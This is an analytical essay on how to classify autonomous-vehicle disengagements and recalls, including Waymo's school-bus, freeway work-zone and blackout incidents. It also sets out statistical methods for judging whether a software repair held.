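Zhang and colleagues used reports from 2014 to 2020. They removed descriptions of fewer than five words and all of Apple's and Uber's reports, which repeated the same information. This left 14,282 reports. Three student workers marked the words that stated a cause or an effect, and the researchers trained a language model on the marked reports. On a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms, the model scored 0.90 out of 1 at finding causes and effects. A related model, which had to sort the causes into categories at the same time, scored 0.75.

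The table below seems to cover the 9,511 disengagements for which the researchers knew who had intervened. The percentages come from their counts, and the examples in the last column are invented.

| Category | Share | How a specification gap could end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% | A rule lets the car brake later than passengers and other drivers expect |
| Planning | 23% | The car has no rule for a street closed by cones |
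| Test driver | 16% | A wary driver stops the car just before it crosses a hose |
| Perception | 14% | The list of object types has no entry for hoses |
| System in general | 10% | The company blames "software" for a missing rule |
| Other driver or vehicle | 4% | A van noses out and the car insists on its right of way |
| Localization and mapping | 3% | The map format cannot represent a temporary closure |
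| Environment | 2% | The design does not provide for flooded lanes |
| Other | 2% | Anything at all |

A specification gap can fall into any of the nine categories because most of them follow the structure of the software. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual structure, in which a sensing module collects data, a perception module works out what is there, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. The survey places the prediction of other road users' movements inside planning, so a "planning" failure can be a misprediction, a missing rule or a program crash, which belong to three different classes. The categories have little meaning for some newer systems, which combine perception, planning and control in a single learned model.

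The study's figures only loosely limit the number of specification gaps. If every planning failure came from a missing or badly ranked rule, gaps would account for at least 23 per cent of the total. If every planning failure came from a misprediction or a crashed program, none of them would be gaps.

Even the categories vary between studies. An earlier study by Boggs and others, as summarized by Song and colleagues, covered reports up to November 2018 and attributed 35 per cent of disengagements to planning, 26 per cent to hardware and software, 21 per cent to perception and 7 per cent to control. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than three times as large a share to control, although the two studies drew on several years of the same reports. Two more years of data and different exclusions may explain some of the difference. The rest probably depends on where each team drew the line between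 a bad plan and bad execution of a good one, since a phrase like "wrong speed" could describe either.

In Ward's analysis of the 2023 reports, an algorithm sorted the 312 different descriptions into eight clusters by the topics they seemed to share, and Ward named each cluster after reading its most common words. The largest, with 54 per cent of all disengagements, is "Safety Protocol Deviations", for discrepancies between the car's decisions and expected safe behaviour. Ward found that 1,926 of its 3,566 disengagements were cases in which an incorrect prediction led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. If the companies' descriptions are right, those cases belong with misreadings, although the cluster's name suggests specification gaps.

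That number, 29 per cent of the year's total, is hard to interpret because of the templates. It could reflect a widespread weakness in prediction, or a few companies with large fleets that reuse the same phrase. Some clusters also seem to be based on the wrong part of the sentence. "Pedal", "pressed" and "velocity" are among the most common words in two clusters that Ward named for navigation problems, which suggests that the algorithm grouped those reports partly by how the driver took over. There are only 312 descriptions, so one person could read them all in a day and would probably learn more than from the clusters.

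### None of 41

Song and colleagues report the finding most favourable to the industry. In 41 of the 168 crashes they studied, the car disengaged before the collision, and they write that none of these disengagements was caused by a problem with the vehicle's perception, hardware or software. They attributed 19 to a precaution by the operator, 16 to a reckless road user, three to an unwanted movement of the car, two to planned tests and one to operator error.

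This is some evidence that broken sensors and crashing programs did not often lead to collisions. If they had, some of the 41 reports would probably have mentioned it, and the companies would have had trouble hiding it in every case. But the sample is small. Even if 7 per cent of such disengagements came from system problems, a run of 41 without one would happen about one time in 20.

The finding does not show that the designs were adequate, because Song and colleagues worked from the companies' descriptions, and "operator precaution" describes what the human did without explaining what worried them. The study also found that disengagements followed 44 per cent of the events in which the automated car slowed down. Operators were possibly uncomfortable with the car's behaviour, but a car that slows down in an odd place can be working as designed.

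The study found no perception, hardware or software fault behind the three unwanted movements, probably because the descriptions were too short to identify a cause. If so, the right code is "cannot tell", and the correct summary is that none of the 41 reports listed a system fault as the cause. The design would be the remaining explanation only if the study's finding were taken literally.

We would also expect few system faults among disengagements that end in a crash. When a planning program fails on an empty road, the driver takes over and there is no crash. Crashes come disproportionately from moments when another vehicle is already too close, so people write about that vehicle afterwards. This may be why the earlier study attributed 89 per cent of disengagements to the system and this one attributed none.

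### Four records

In June 2019 an Apple test car's system ended autonomous mode on a street. Zhang and colleagues reproduce Apple's description, "Motion planning timed out". The planner had failed to produce a path in the time allowed, so the obvious code is malfunction.

But a planner can also run out of time because no path satisfies all its rules. If a van blocks the lane and the only way round crosses a solid line, a planner that may never cross one can search until it times out. The event would then be a gap of priority. The code is "cannot tell" because the cause could be a malfunction, a badly ranked rule, or a computer that works as built but is too slow. Engineers could find out which by replaying the scene. If the planner times out there every time and almost nowhere else, the street is causing the timeouts. The log of rejected paths would show which rule eliminated them.

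In the 2023 entry quoted earlier, the driver judged that the car was too close to the edge of its lane or road. The entry also lists fair weather and a dry road. The company suggests that the car had a problem detecting objects or lanes, which would make the failure a misreading.

The driver's estimate may also have been wrong, in which case the car was fine. Or the car may have located the boundary correctly and moved towards it on purpose, perhaps to leave room for a cyclist on the other side. If so, the design allows a smaller margin than a person would. The code is again "cannot tell", with misperception the most likely answer because the company names it. Deciding between these explanations would require the distance the car measured and the true distance at the same moment. If they agree, the software read the boundary correctly, and the planned margin is the next thing to examine.

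**Lane changes into other cars.** In August 2026, Avride recalled the software on 223 automated cars that it tests with an operator on board. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride wrote, describes cars that veered or changed lanes without properly yielding to a vehicle alongside. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents that Avride reported between December 2025 and April 2026.

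Avride's explanation is nearly impossible to classify. The company attributes the behaviour to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the automated driving system may carry out inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence". High confidence in a wrong manoeuvre suggests that the software misjudged the other vehicle's position or path.

Avride's remedy, however, suggests a specification gap. The company added constraints on sideways manoeuvres, restricted the lanes that a car may move into, and stopped the software from carrying out a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict. This last change can help only when the software identifies the conflict. If it used to identify some conflicts and change lanes anyway, a rule was missing from the design or ranked too low. But companies also use stricter rules to make up for weak prediction, by requiring more space than they would if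 they trusted their forecasts.

The best provisional code for the recall as a whole is "rule missing, wrong or wrongly ranked", but any single incident has to be coded "cannot tell". Avride released three updates between January and March 2026, so the 21 incidents may involve several versions of the software and more than one cause. To code them separately, we would need each incident's software version and the conflicts the car had identified when it began to move across. Avride was in a position to do this because it reviewed the incidents together with its disengagement data and near-miss records, and no outsider has all of that data.

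**Pony.ai's shutdown.** On October 28, 2021, a Pony.ai car was driving in Fremont, California, in what NHTSA calls "driverless autonomous mode". It turned right onto Fremont Boulevard, changed lanes to the left and touched a centre divider, according to the company's collision report, *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), which the DMV published and the AI Incident Database reproduces. A coder who had only that description would suspect a badly planned lane change or a misperceived divider.

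Pony.ai's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (NHTSA, 2022), points instead to the false alarm described earlier, in which a diagnostic check misread a harmless rounding difference and shut down the ADS. The car's momentum then carried it into a small sign on the median.

The false alarm was a malfunction. If the check had worked properly, the ADS would have kept driving and presumably completed the lane change. NHTSA took the same view when it acknowledged the recall under the heading *Software Error May Cause ADS Shutdown* (2022). Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day.

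The false alarm was a malfunction, but the response to it was a specification gap by the test that separates gaps from other failures. The design did not provide a safe way to stop once the car's location estimate became unreliable, which is the dangerous situation the check exists to detect. As the recall report describes the design, a correct alarm would also have shut down the ADS in the middle of a lane change, with nobody in the driver's seat, and the car would still have rolled on. Every component would have worked as intended, and the car could have hit the same sign.

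Pony.ai could object that the design did include a fallback, such as automatic braking, which failed or had too little time to work. The recall report mentions no fallback, but it was written to describe a defect, not the whole system. An engineer might also defend the shutdown as a sensible general response to an internal contradiction. That defense is fair when a test driver is on board to take over, and Pony.ai may have written the rule for that kind of testing and kept it after removing the driver. At Level 4, however, the system has to perform the fallback itself, according to Tang and colleagues' summary of the SAE levels.

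This event is therefore best coded as a triggering malfunction and, with less certainty, a missing rule that turned the malfunction into a crash. The distinction affects the repair. Pony.ai's recall report lists only a change to the diagnostic check. Unless the company also changed what happens after a shutdown, another alarm, true or false, could have led to a similar crash. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the state's 2026 rules now require companies to describe how a driverless vehicle comes to a controlled stop if a failure keeps the ADS from reaching a minimal risk condition.

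### Checking whether two coders agree

Many of these judgments are close, so one person's coding is hard to trust. The usual safeguard is to have two people classify the same records independently and compare their answers. In an invented example, two coders sort 100 disengagement reports. To stay small, the table combines the two gap classes into "gap" and the other four into "other cause".

| | Coder B: gap | Coder B: other cause | Coder B: cannot tell | Total |
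|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: gap | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Coder A: other cause | 3 | 45 | 7 | 55 |
| Coder A: cannot tell | 5 | 6 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 55 | 25 | 100 |

The coders agree on 12 + 45 + 14 = 71 of the 100 records. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, even if they assigned their labels at random in the same proportions:

0.20 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.405

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes the share expected by chance:

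(0.71 − 0.405) ÷ (1 − 0.405) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These coders achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This shows that the classes mean something to both coders, but they agreed too little for either coder's list to be reliable.

The overall figure also doesn't show how well the coders agreed on gaps. Each coder labeled 20 records as gaps, but they agreed on only 12 of the 28 that at least one of them labeled that way. In nine of the 16 disputed cases, the other coder answered "cannot tell". Those nine disputes are probably about how much evidence a coder needs before inferring what the design contained, and a written rule could settle many of them. The coders should then test the rule on fresh records, because they may remember what they decided about the old ones in the discussion.

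Published studies are less reassuring on this point than they seem. Zhang and colleagues report quality scores of about 0.98 for each of their three student workers, but the students were marking which words in a description stated a cause and which category the cause belonged to. They could all agree that "planning discrepancy" concerns planning without knowing what happened on the road. Song and colleagues had one author code every crash for consistency, so nobody can calculate how often a second coder would have disagreed.

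Either of the two coders in the example could truthfully report that 20 per cent of the disengagements showed a specification gap. It would be more informative to report that both found a gap in 12 per cent, at least one did in 28 per cent, and neither could classify 14 per cent.

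## School buses and freeway work zones: how to test whether a repair held

If no new incidents are reported after a company changes its software to close a specification gap, the change may have worked, the cars may not have met the same situation again, or nobody may have been watching when they did. Two Waymo recalls show how hard it is to tell which. In one, cars drove past stopped school buses, and in the other they drove into closed freeway lanes. Each time, Waymo named a cause and updated every affected car, but its cars did much the same thing again within months.

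### A rule for buses, ranked too high

When an American school bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers have to stop and wait until the arm goes back in. This rule is written down, and any robotaxi designer would know it.

Waymo released a new version of its driverless software on August 20, 2025, and deployed it broadly in mid-September. On September 22, one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on with the stop arm still out. Waymo found this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote.

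NHTSA learned of the problem from the news and opened an investigation on October 17. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes an event in Atlanta, also on September 22. A Waymo came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo does not say where its own first case happened, so the two may be the same event. The agency had only this one report, but it reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done this before.

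The best evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had cameras on its buses to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm. By late November the district had documented 19 passes by Waymos. None of the state and federal records described earlier would have included them, because California's rules don't apply in Texas and the cars hit nothing. The cameras recorded passes whether or not the car or the company noticed a problem. Some of the videos also show human drivers passing the bus alongside the automated cars, according to Education Week (2026). The Los Angeles school district told the same publication that it had no documented incidents, but that is reassuring only if someone there was recording cars that passed its buses.

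Waymo's engineers found a cause in October while investigating a rise in such passes. The design included features to keep the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Those features were older than the August release, but the release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software began to classify cars waiting for school buses as impeding them, and a car could then move off to get out of the bus's way.

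So the software misread the scene, and one of its rules was ranked wrongly. Better prediction would have prevented most of the passes, since a bus that is loading children is not about to move. But even a car that is blocking the bus must stay put while the stop arm is out, so the ranking was wrong regardless of the predictions. It had probably been wrong for a long time, but nobody noticed because the old predictions seldom brought the two rules into conflict.

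Waymo says its new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. The ranking was a sensible place to make the repair, because a later change to the predictions should not bring the same behaviour back. Waymo decided on October 30 to send out the update ahead of its normal schedule, and the update reached the last affected car on November 17.

The recall came afterwards. On November 24, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it, and whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on December 5, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall papers for 3,067 vehicles on December 10.

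### Passes after the update

By then the district had said the updates were not working. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a Waymo that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* gives the district's count as five violations in November and another on December 1. The November cars may not have had the update yet, but the December 1 car must have had it if Waymo's dates are right.

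In its recall report, filed nine days after that event, Waymo counted 12 citations related to the behaviour it had repaired, the last on November 14. The December pass is not among them, either because the police issued no citation for it or because Waymo attributed it to a different cause.

The district was counting outcomes, while Waymo was counting events that it attributed to one cause. Engineers need Waymo's kind of count to find out whether a particular change worked. The district's kind is safer for judging whether a repair held, because the company decides which cause an event belongs to, and a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever the cause. NHTSA also counts outcomes. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on December 3, covers any pass of a school bus with its stop arm out.

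On January 12, 2026, a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, is examining the incident as case HWY26FH007. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the event from video. The bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, a road with no median, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

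An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car going the same way as the Waymo passed the bus. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

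The Waymo followed its rule for stopping and did so before any human driver stopped. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved off to avoid impeding the bus, so the November repair may have worked as intended and had no bearing on this event. The car was unsure whether the signals were active, which is a weakness of perception, and a remote agent then gave it a false answer. The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake, but the agent may have been influenced by the four cars that had already passed as if there were no signals. The agent was in Michigan, so the error cannot be attributed to Waymo's use of overseas staff with Philippine driving licences.

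A rule may also be missing. Waiting another minute at a school bus causes almost no harm, but passing it wrongly can kill a child, so one hurried "No" from a remote agent should not be enough to release the car. The design might require a second agent to agree, or require the car to see that the arm had gone in. With a second agent's agreement, a robotaxi could still get past an empty bus parked for the day, a little later, so asking the first agent would not be pointless. In its letter of December 3, NHTSA had already asked Waymo for the criteria by which the software or a remote agent decides that a car may proceed. Waymo's answer would show whether the design had such a safeguard. Without that answer, the event should be recorded as a misread scene and a human error, with a missing rule as a possibility.

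The NTSB also learned of a January 14 pass involving a bus on a special-needs route. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a March 25 pass.

### What "most" can mean

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

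It would be natural to conclude that the repair made no difference. But the two periods have different lengths. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the update was complete. Between then and the opening of the query, there were roughly 35 school weeks, allowing for holidays. If NHTSA counted incidents over the whole time and the weekly rate never changed, about 80 per cent of them would have come after the update:

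35 ÷ (9 + 35) ≈ 0.80

If 60 per cent of the incidents came after the update, that would therefore be a majority, but the weekly rate would still have dropped by more than half. If 95 per cent did, the rate would have risen about fivefold. The break-even share would be lower if NHTSA stopped counting in the spring. Outsiders cannot calculate the change because NHTSA marked the totals as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The query shows that Waymos went on passing school buses after the update, but not whether they did so less often.

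### Cones, closed ramps and an "and/or"

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. One of its cars drove into a work zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more drove into work zones on April 19. All six entered by driving past signs that marked a ramp as closed for planned construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's ability to identify closures.

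On May 18, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger, Elliot Slade, later told CBS News that on a ride that month, he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19, decided on a recall on June 8 and filed it on June 17.

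NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo again wrote, covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognize the work zone. The "and/or" leaves open whether a particular car ranked a rule wrongly, misread the scene, or both.

At that stage, Waymo had given little detail about the remedy beyond promising better performance around work zones. In the amended filing, which NHTSA received on July 2, Waymo says the car will recognize work zones better, prioritize them over other freeway hazards, and slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Better recognition is an improvement in performance, while the change in priority closes a gap in the specification. The reduction in speed looks like a rule that the design had lacked. A human driver who finds cones on both sides and a paving machine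 ahead slows down at once, before working out how the car got there.

So both causes were probably present across the 13 events. Misreading better explains the Phoenix events, since Waymo says the cars did not recognize the signs. Even that failure could be a specification gap, if the software had no category for a sign closing a ramp. The recall covers every version of the software from March 2022 onwards, so the problem did not begin with a single release, as the school bus problem did. The weakness was probably there from the start and became apparent when the cars began to encounter many freeway closures.

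Waymo began installing the new software on June 16 and resumed some freeway operations on June 25. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. On July 29, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return, so the first month may have involved few public rides.

On November 5, a little over four months after freeway driving resumed, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, which means driving slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

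The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11 and made the order public on November 17. It cited both events and said they had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions after May. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, so it appears to allow tests with a driver. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Scripps News. As of November 18, the DMV had given no date for lifting the ban.

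The two November events provide different evidence about the June repair. On US 101, cars that should have had the remedy did what it was supposed to prevent. One such event is enough to refute a claim that the gap is closed, but not a claim that incursions have become rarer. For the traffic break, Waymo's list of changes includes a better response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". If the patrol cars were slowing traffic on an open stretch of road, the June repair did not cover them. The event would then point to a neighbouring gap, perhaps that the car has no concept of a police car blocking several lanes by weaving across them. The car could also have misread the patrol cars' lights. The DMV had good reason to treat both events as dangerous, but someone keeping a list of gaps should enter them separately.

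### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose that a repaired fleet has driven for a while without an event. How low must the true rate be?

If each exposure, such as a mile, carries the same small chance *p* of an event, and exposures are independent, the chance of no events in *N* exposures is (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. For small *p*, this is approximately *e* to the power −*pN*, which falls to 5 per cent when *pN* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Any rate higher than 3/*N* would therefore have produced a run with no events less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 3/*N* the 95 per cent upper bound.

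In an invented example, a fleet had 12 incursions into work zones in 3 million freeway miles, or one per 250,000 miles. The company updates its software. To show any improvement at all, it needs a clean run long enough to bring the upper bound down to the old rate:

3 ÷ *N* = 1 ÷ 250,000, so *N* = 750,000 miles

To show a tenfold improvement, the fleet needs ten times as many clean miles, or 7.5 million, which is more than twice the distance over which the problem was found. A company that announces success after 250,000 clean miles has shown very little, because an unrepaired fleet would have a clean run of that length about 37 per cent of the time.

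These figures assume the old rate is known exactly, but it is estimated from only 12 events. A stricter method is to calculate the probability that all 12 would have fallen in the first 3 million miles by chance if the repair had changed nothing. For that probability to drop to 5 per cent, the clean run has to be about 850,000 miles. The tenfold claim requires about 8.5 million. The simple rule is close enough for most purposes, though it slightly favours the company.

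A new incursion does not end the test, but it makes it longer:

| Incursions since the repair | Miles needed to show any improvement | Miles needed to show a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750,000 | 7.5 million |
| 1 | 1.2 million | 11.9 million |
| 2 | 1.6 million | 15.7 million |
| 3 | 1.9 million | 19.4 million |

The company should choose the distance before it starts. If it keeps extending the run after each incursion until the results look good, it gives itself extra chances to pass by luck.

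The same rule can be applied to Waymo's statement that it has had no citations for passing school buses since March. Before the update, Waymo received the 12 citations it linked to the defect within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. April to early November 2026 included about 20 school weeks. If Waymo received none in that time, the upper bound on the rate is 3/20, or 0.15 a week, about a tenth of the earlier rate.

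This is better evidence than it first seems, and it is consistent with NHTSA's finding. The incidents after November 2025 may have been concentrated in the winter, and later changes by Waymo may have fixed what the repair described in the recall did not. But citations are an unreliable measure of incidents. The district has to review the video and pass it on, and the police have to act on it, so citations can fall when a clerk leaves, even if incidents don't. A school week is also a rough measure of exposure, since nobody outside Waymo knows how many buses its cars encountered.

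### Counting encounters instead of miles

A car can enter a work zone only when it encounters one. Suppose the fleet in the invented example encountered a work zone every 5,000 miles. It then had 600 encounters in its 3 million miles and failed at 12 of them, or one in 50.

After the repair, the company also starts routing its cars around planned closures, so they meet a work zone only once every 50,000 miles. The cars complete the 750,000 clean miles but meet only 15 work zones. A fleet that still failed at one in 50 would get through 15 without an incursion about 74 per cent of the time, so passing the mileage test is weak evidence that the repair worked. The company needs 150 clean encounters to show any improvement and 1,500 to show a tenfold one.

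Waymo's work-zone remedy included operational changes of this kind, which keep its cars out of planned closures. That is good for safety, but a lane closed at short notice to fix a burst pipe won't be on any list of planned closures, so there the car depends on its software.

NHTSA seems to have recognized the value of this denominator. In its December 3 letter, it asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was involved in each incident. With both answers, the agency could calculate a failure rate per encounter before and after the update.

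Encounters are better counted from someone else's records than from the cars' own detections. A car that fails to recognize a work zone will not log an encounter with one, so the worst failures drop out of the count of encounters, and perhaps out of the count of failures as well. For work zones, an analyst could match the road authority's record of lane closures with the cars' position logs. For school buses, the district's cameras could record both the cars that stopped and the cars that didn't.

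Encounters also have to be reasonably independent. Three Waymos entered the closure on US 101, but they ran the same company's software and met the same cones, so they are closer to one test than to three. The seven cars of May 18 raise the same doubt. Successes are just as easy to overcount. If 100 robotaxis pass one well-lit closure correctly in a night, the company has learned little about the next closure. It's safer to count separate work zones, and to count closed ramps separately from coned-off lanes, because success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

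### New software and new cities

The rule assumes that the rate stays constant, but a new software version can change it suddenly, as Waymo's recall shows. The features that made cars yield to priority vehicles had been in the software before August 2025 without causing this behaviour. Then a change to a different part of the system, the prediction of other road users, made cars leave school buses too early. Waymo therefore couldn't use correct waits under the old version as evidence that the new one would wait correctly.

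A strict tester would therefore restart the count with every release. Companies can fairly object that this makes the test impossible to pass, since they may replace the software long before it has encountered 1,500 work zones. They can also argue that many changes, such as a new way of choosing a parking space, have nothing to do with freeway cones. But it can be hard to predict what a change will affect, and Waymo presumably did not expect better predictions to change how its cars responded to school buses.

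A reasonable compromise is to restart by default and let the company carry over old encounters if it can justify doing so. It could replay the recorded sensor data from each encounter through the new version and check that the car still plans to stay out. Replay works well for cones, which do not react to the car, but less well for a police officer in a moving patrol car, whose next move depends on what the robotaxi does.

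A new city raises a similar problem because the software is the same but the encounters are different. The April incursions in Phoenix involved signs at closed ramps, and the May incursions in the Bay Area involved gaps between cones. Even if the cars had handled the ramps without error, that would not have shown whether they could handle the gaps. Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September 2026, two months before its pause, and its experience elsewhere would be evidence about Austin only to the extent that Texas crews mark closures the same way.

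The DMV's ban makes the next test harder to run. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles, but it can no longer run them driverless on California's freeways. It says it will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. A specialist who sees the car heading for a gap in the cones will rightly take over, so there will be no incursion to count. Each takeover therefore has to count as a failure unless a simulation shows that the car would have stayed out of the work zone. Until April, Waymo would have had to report these takeovers to the state as disengagements, but now the DMV will probably see them only if it asks.

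## Blackouts, floods and emergency scenes: gaps that official records miss

The school bus passes in Austin became known because the school district had its own cameras. Other specification gaps have appeared in fire department reports, calls to city hotlines, passengers' videos and press investigations, none of which companies are required to produce. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, encounter situations "that they have no script to handle", which is a fair lay description of unmodelled situations. Most of the article's examples involve no crash.

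### A district of dark signals

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it may proceed, and waits for a response. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post about the outage, says the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

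As in earlier outages, the cars had no notable trouble at first, detecting dark signals from about noon. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote agents rose far above normal, the agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back.

The company blames the scale of the outage. Nightfall may have contributed, since an unlit signal is harder to identify in the dark and the sun sets in San Francisco at about 4:55 p.m. in late December.

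Waiting can spread even when every car follows its design and no agent makes a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 agents each take half a minute to confirm a dark signal, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If 100 cars each send a request after every five minutes of driving, the agents receive at most 20 a minute and can keep up. With 400 cars, they would receive 80 a minute if all the cars kept moving. Instead, cars collect at junctions until only 200 are moving, because 200 moving cars send the 40 requests a minute that the agents can handle. The other 200 stand still, each for about five minutes at a time.

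So the design covered a single dark signal, but apparently not a whole district of them, where hundreds of cars reach one dark signal after another and all ask for help at once. Waymo's fix supports this reading. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context they lacked and reduces their requests. It has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

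The cars were designed to keep waiting when a remote agent's answer was late, which was a poor rule. Human drivers who are unsure at a dark junction still go when their turn comes, or pull out of the way, because other people are waiting behind them, and the cars broke this unwritten norm. An engineer might call the event a performance insufficiency rather than a specification gap, because the same design could have coped if there had been more agents. But more agents would only have raised the number of cars at which the queue formed.

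Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre as saying of the blackout, "This is not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. Koopman suggests in the same article that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill would be a good way to test the repair without waiting for another blackout. It should include the hours when power has returned to some junctions but not others, because a car set to expect dark signals throughout a region may be slower to recognize a working one. It should also include another kind of emergency, because the new regional marking would not help if an earthquake or a burst water main made hundreds of cars request help with a different problem.

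### How long the streets were blocked

Nobody outside Waymo knows how long its cars were stopped. The company counted 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., when 829 of its cars spent some time there. The Utilities Commission defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If every stop had lasted only 120 seconds, the total would be about 53 hours, and the true figure must be higher.

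The cars were not blocking traffic for all of that time. Waymo says the count includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers and routine events such as a crowded merge. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, including some that had parked out of the way.

The city's records contain fewer events but show more of their effects. In its account of a hearing on March 2, 2026, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It says Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Lightsource reports that a bus passenger complained to 311, the city's non-emergency line, about waiting almost 15 minutes to cross one junction.

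City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that responders had to move many of the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two such cases, and SFCTA confirms only "at least two". The city's own record-keeping may partly explain the difference. A spokesperson quoted by Futurism said that dispatchers spent most of their time on these calls on hold, but that the city could not document this in detail.

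Waymo was slow to release information. At a hearing on January 9, it claimed that the number of stops was confidential, as Axios reported that day in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the figure three weeks later. Waymo said it did so voluntarily, but The Voice of San Francisco cites a newspaper report that a judge had reprimanded the company for withholding it. In March, Waymo apologized for the disruption but still declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," the manager of its incident response programme said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

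If California's immobilization reports had existed in December, they would have covered at most about 4 per cent of the stops, because they include only cars that a human had to retrieve or drive out of an active lane. The Utilities Commission's count also includes the rest, so it is a much better official record for finding gaps of this kind. But Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stops in its quarterly reports, so the public learned the number only because this outage was large enough that a judge asked for it.

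Observers also can't tell why a row of robotaxis has stopped just by looking at it. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction caused at least 100 to stop in the road in Wuhan, China. A bystander's video of that event would look much like one from San Francisco, where the cars were working as designed.

### Water of unknown depth

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo vehicle drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, at roughly 40 miles per hour, and the flood swept it away. In May, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to the Dallas Observer. It had already restricted driving in bad weather, updated its maps and installed interim software.

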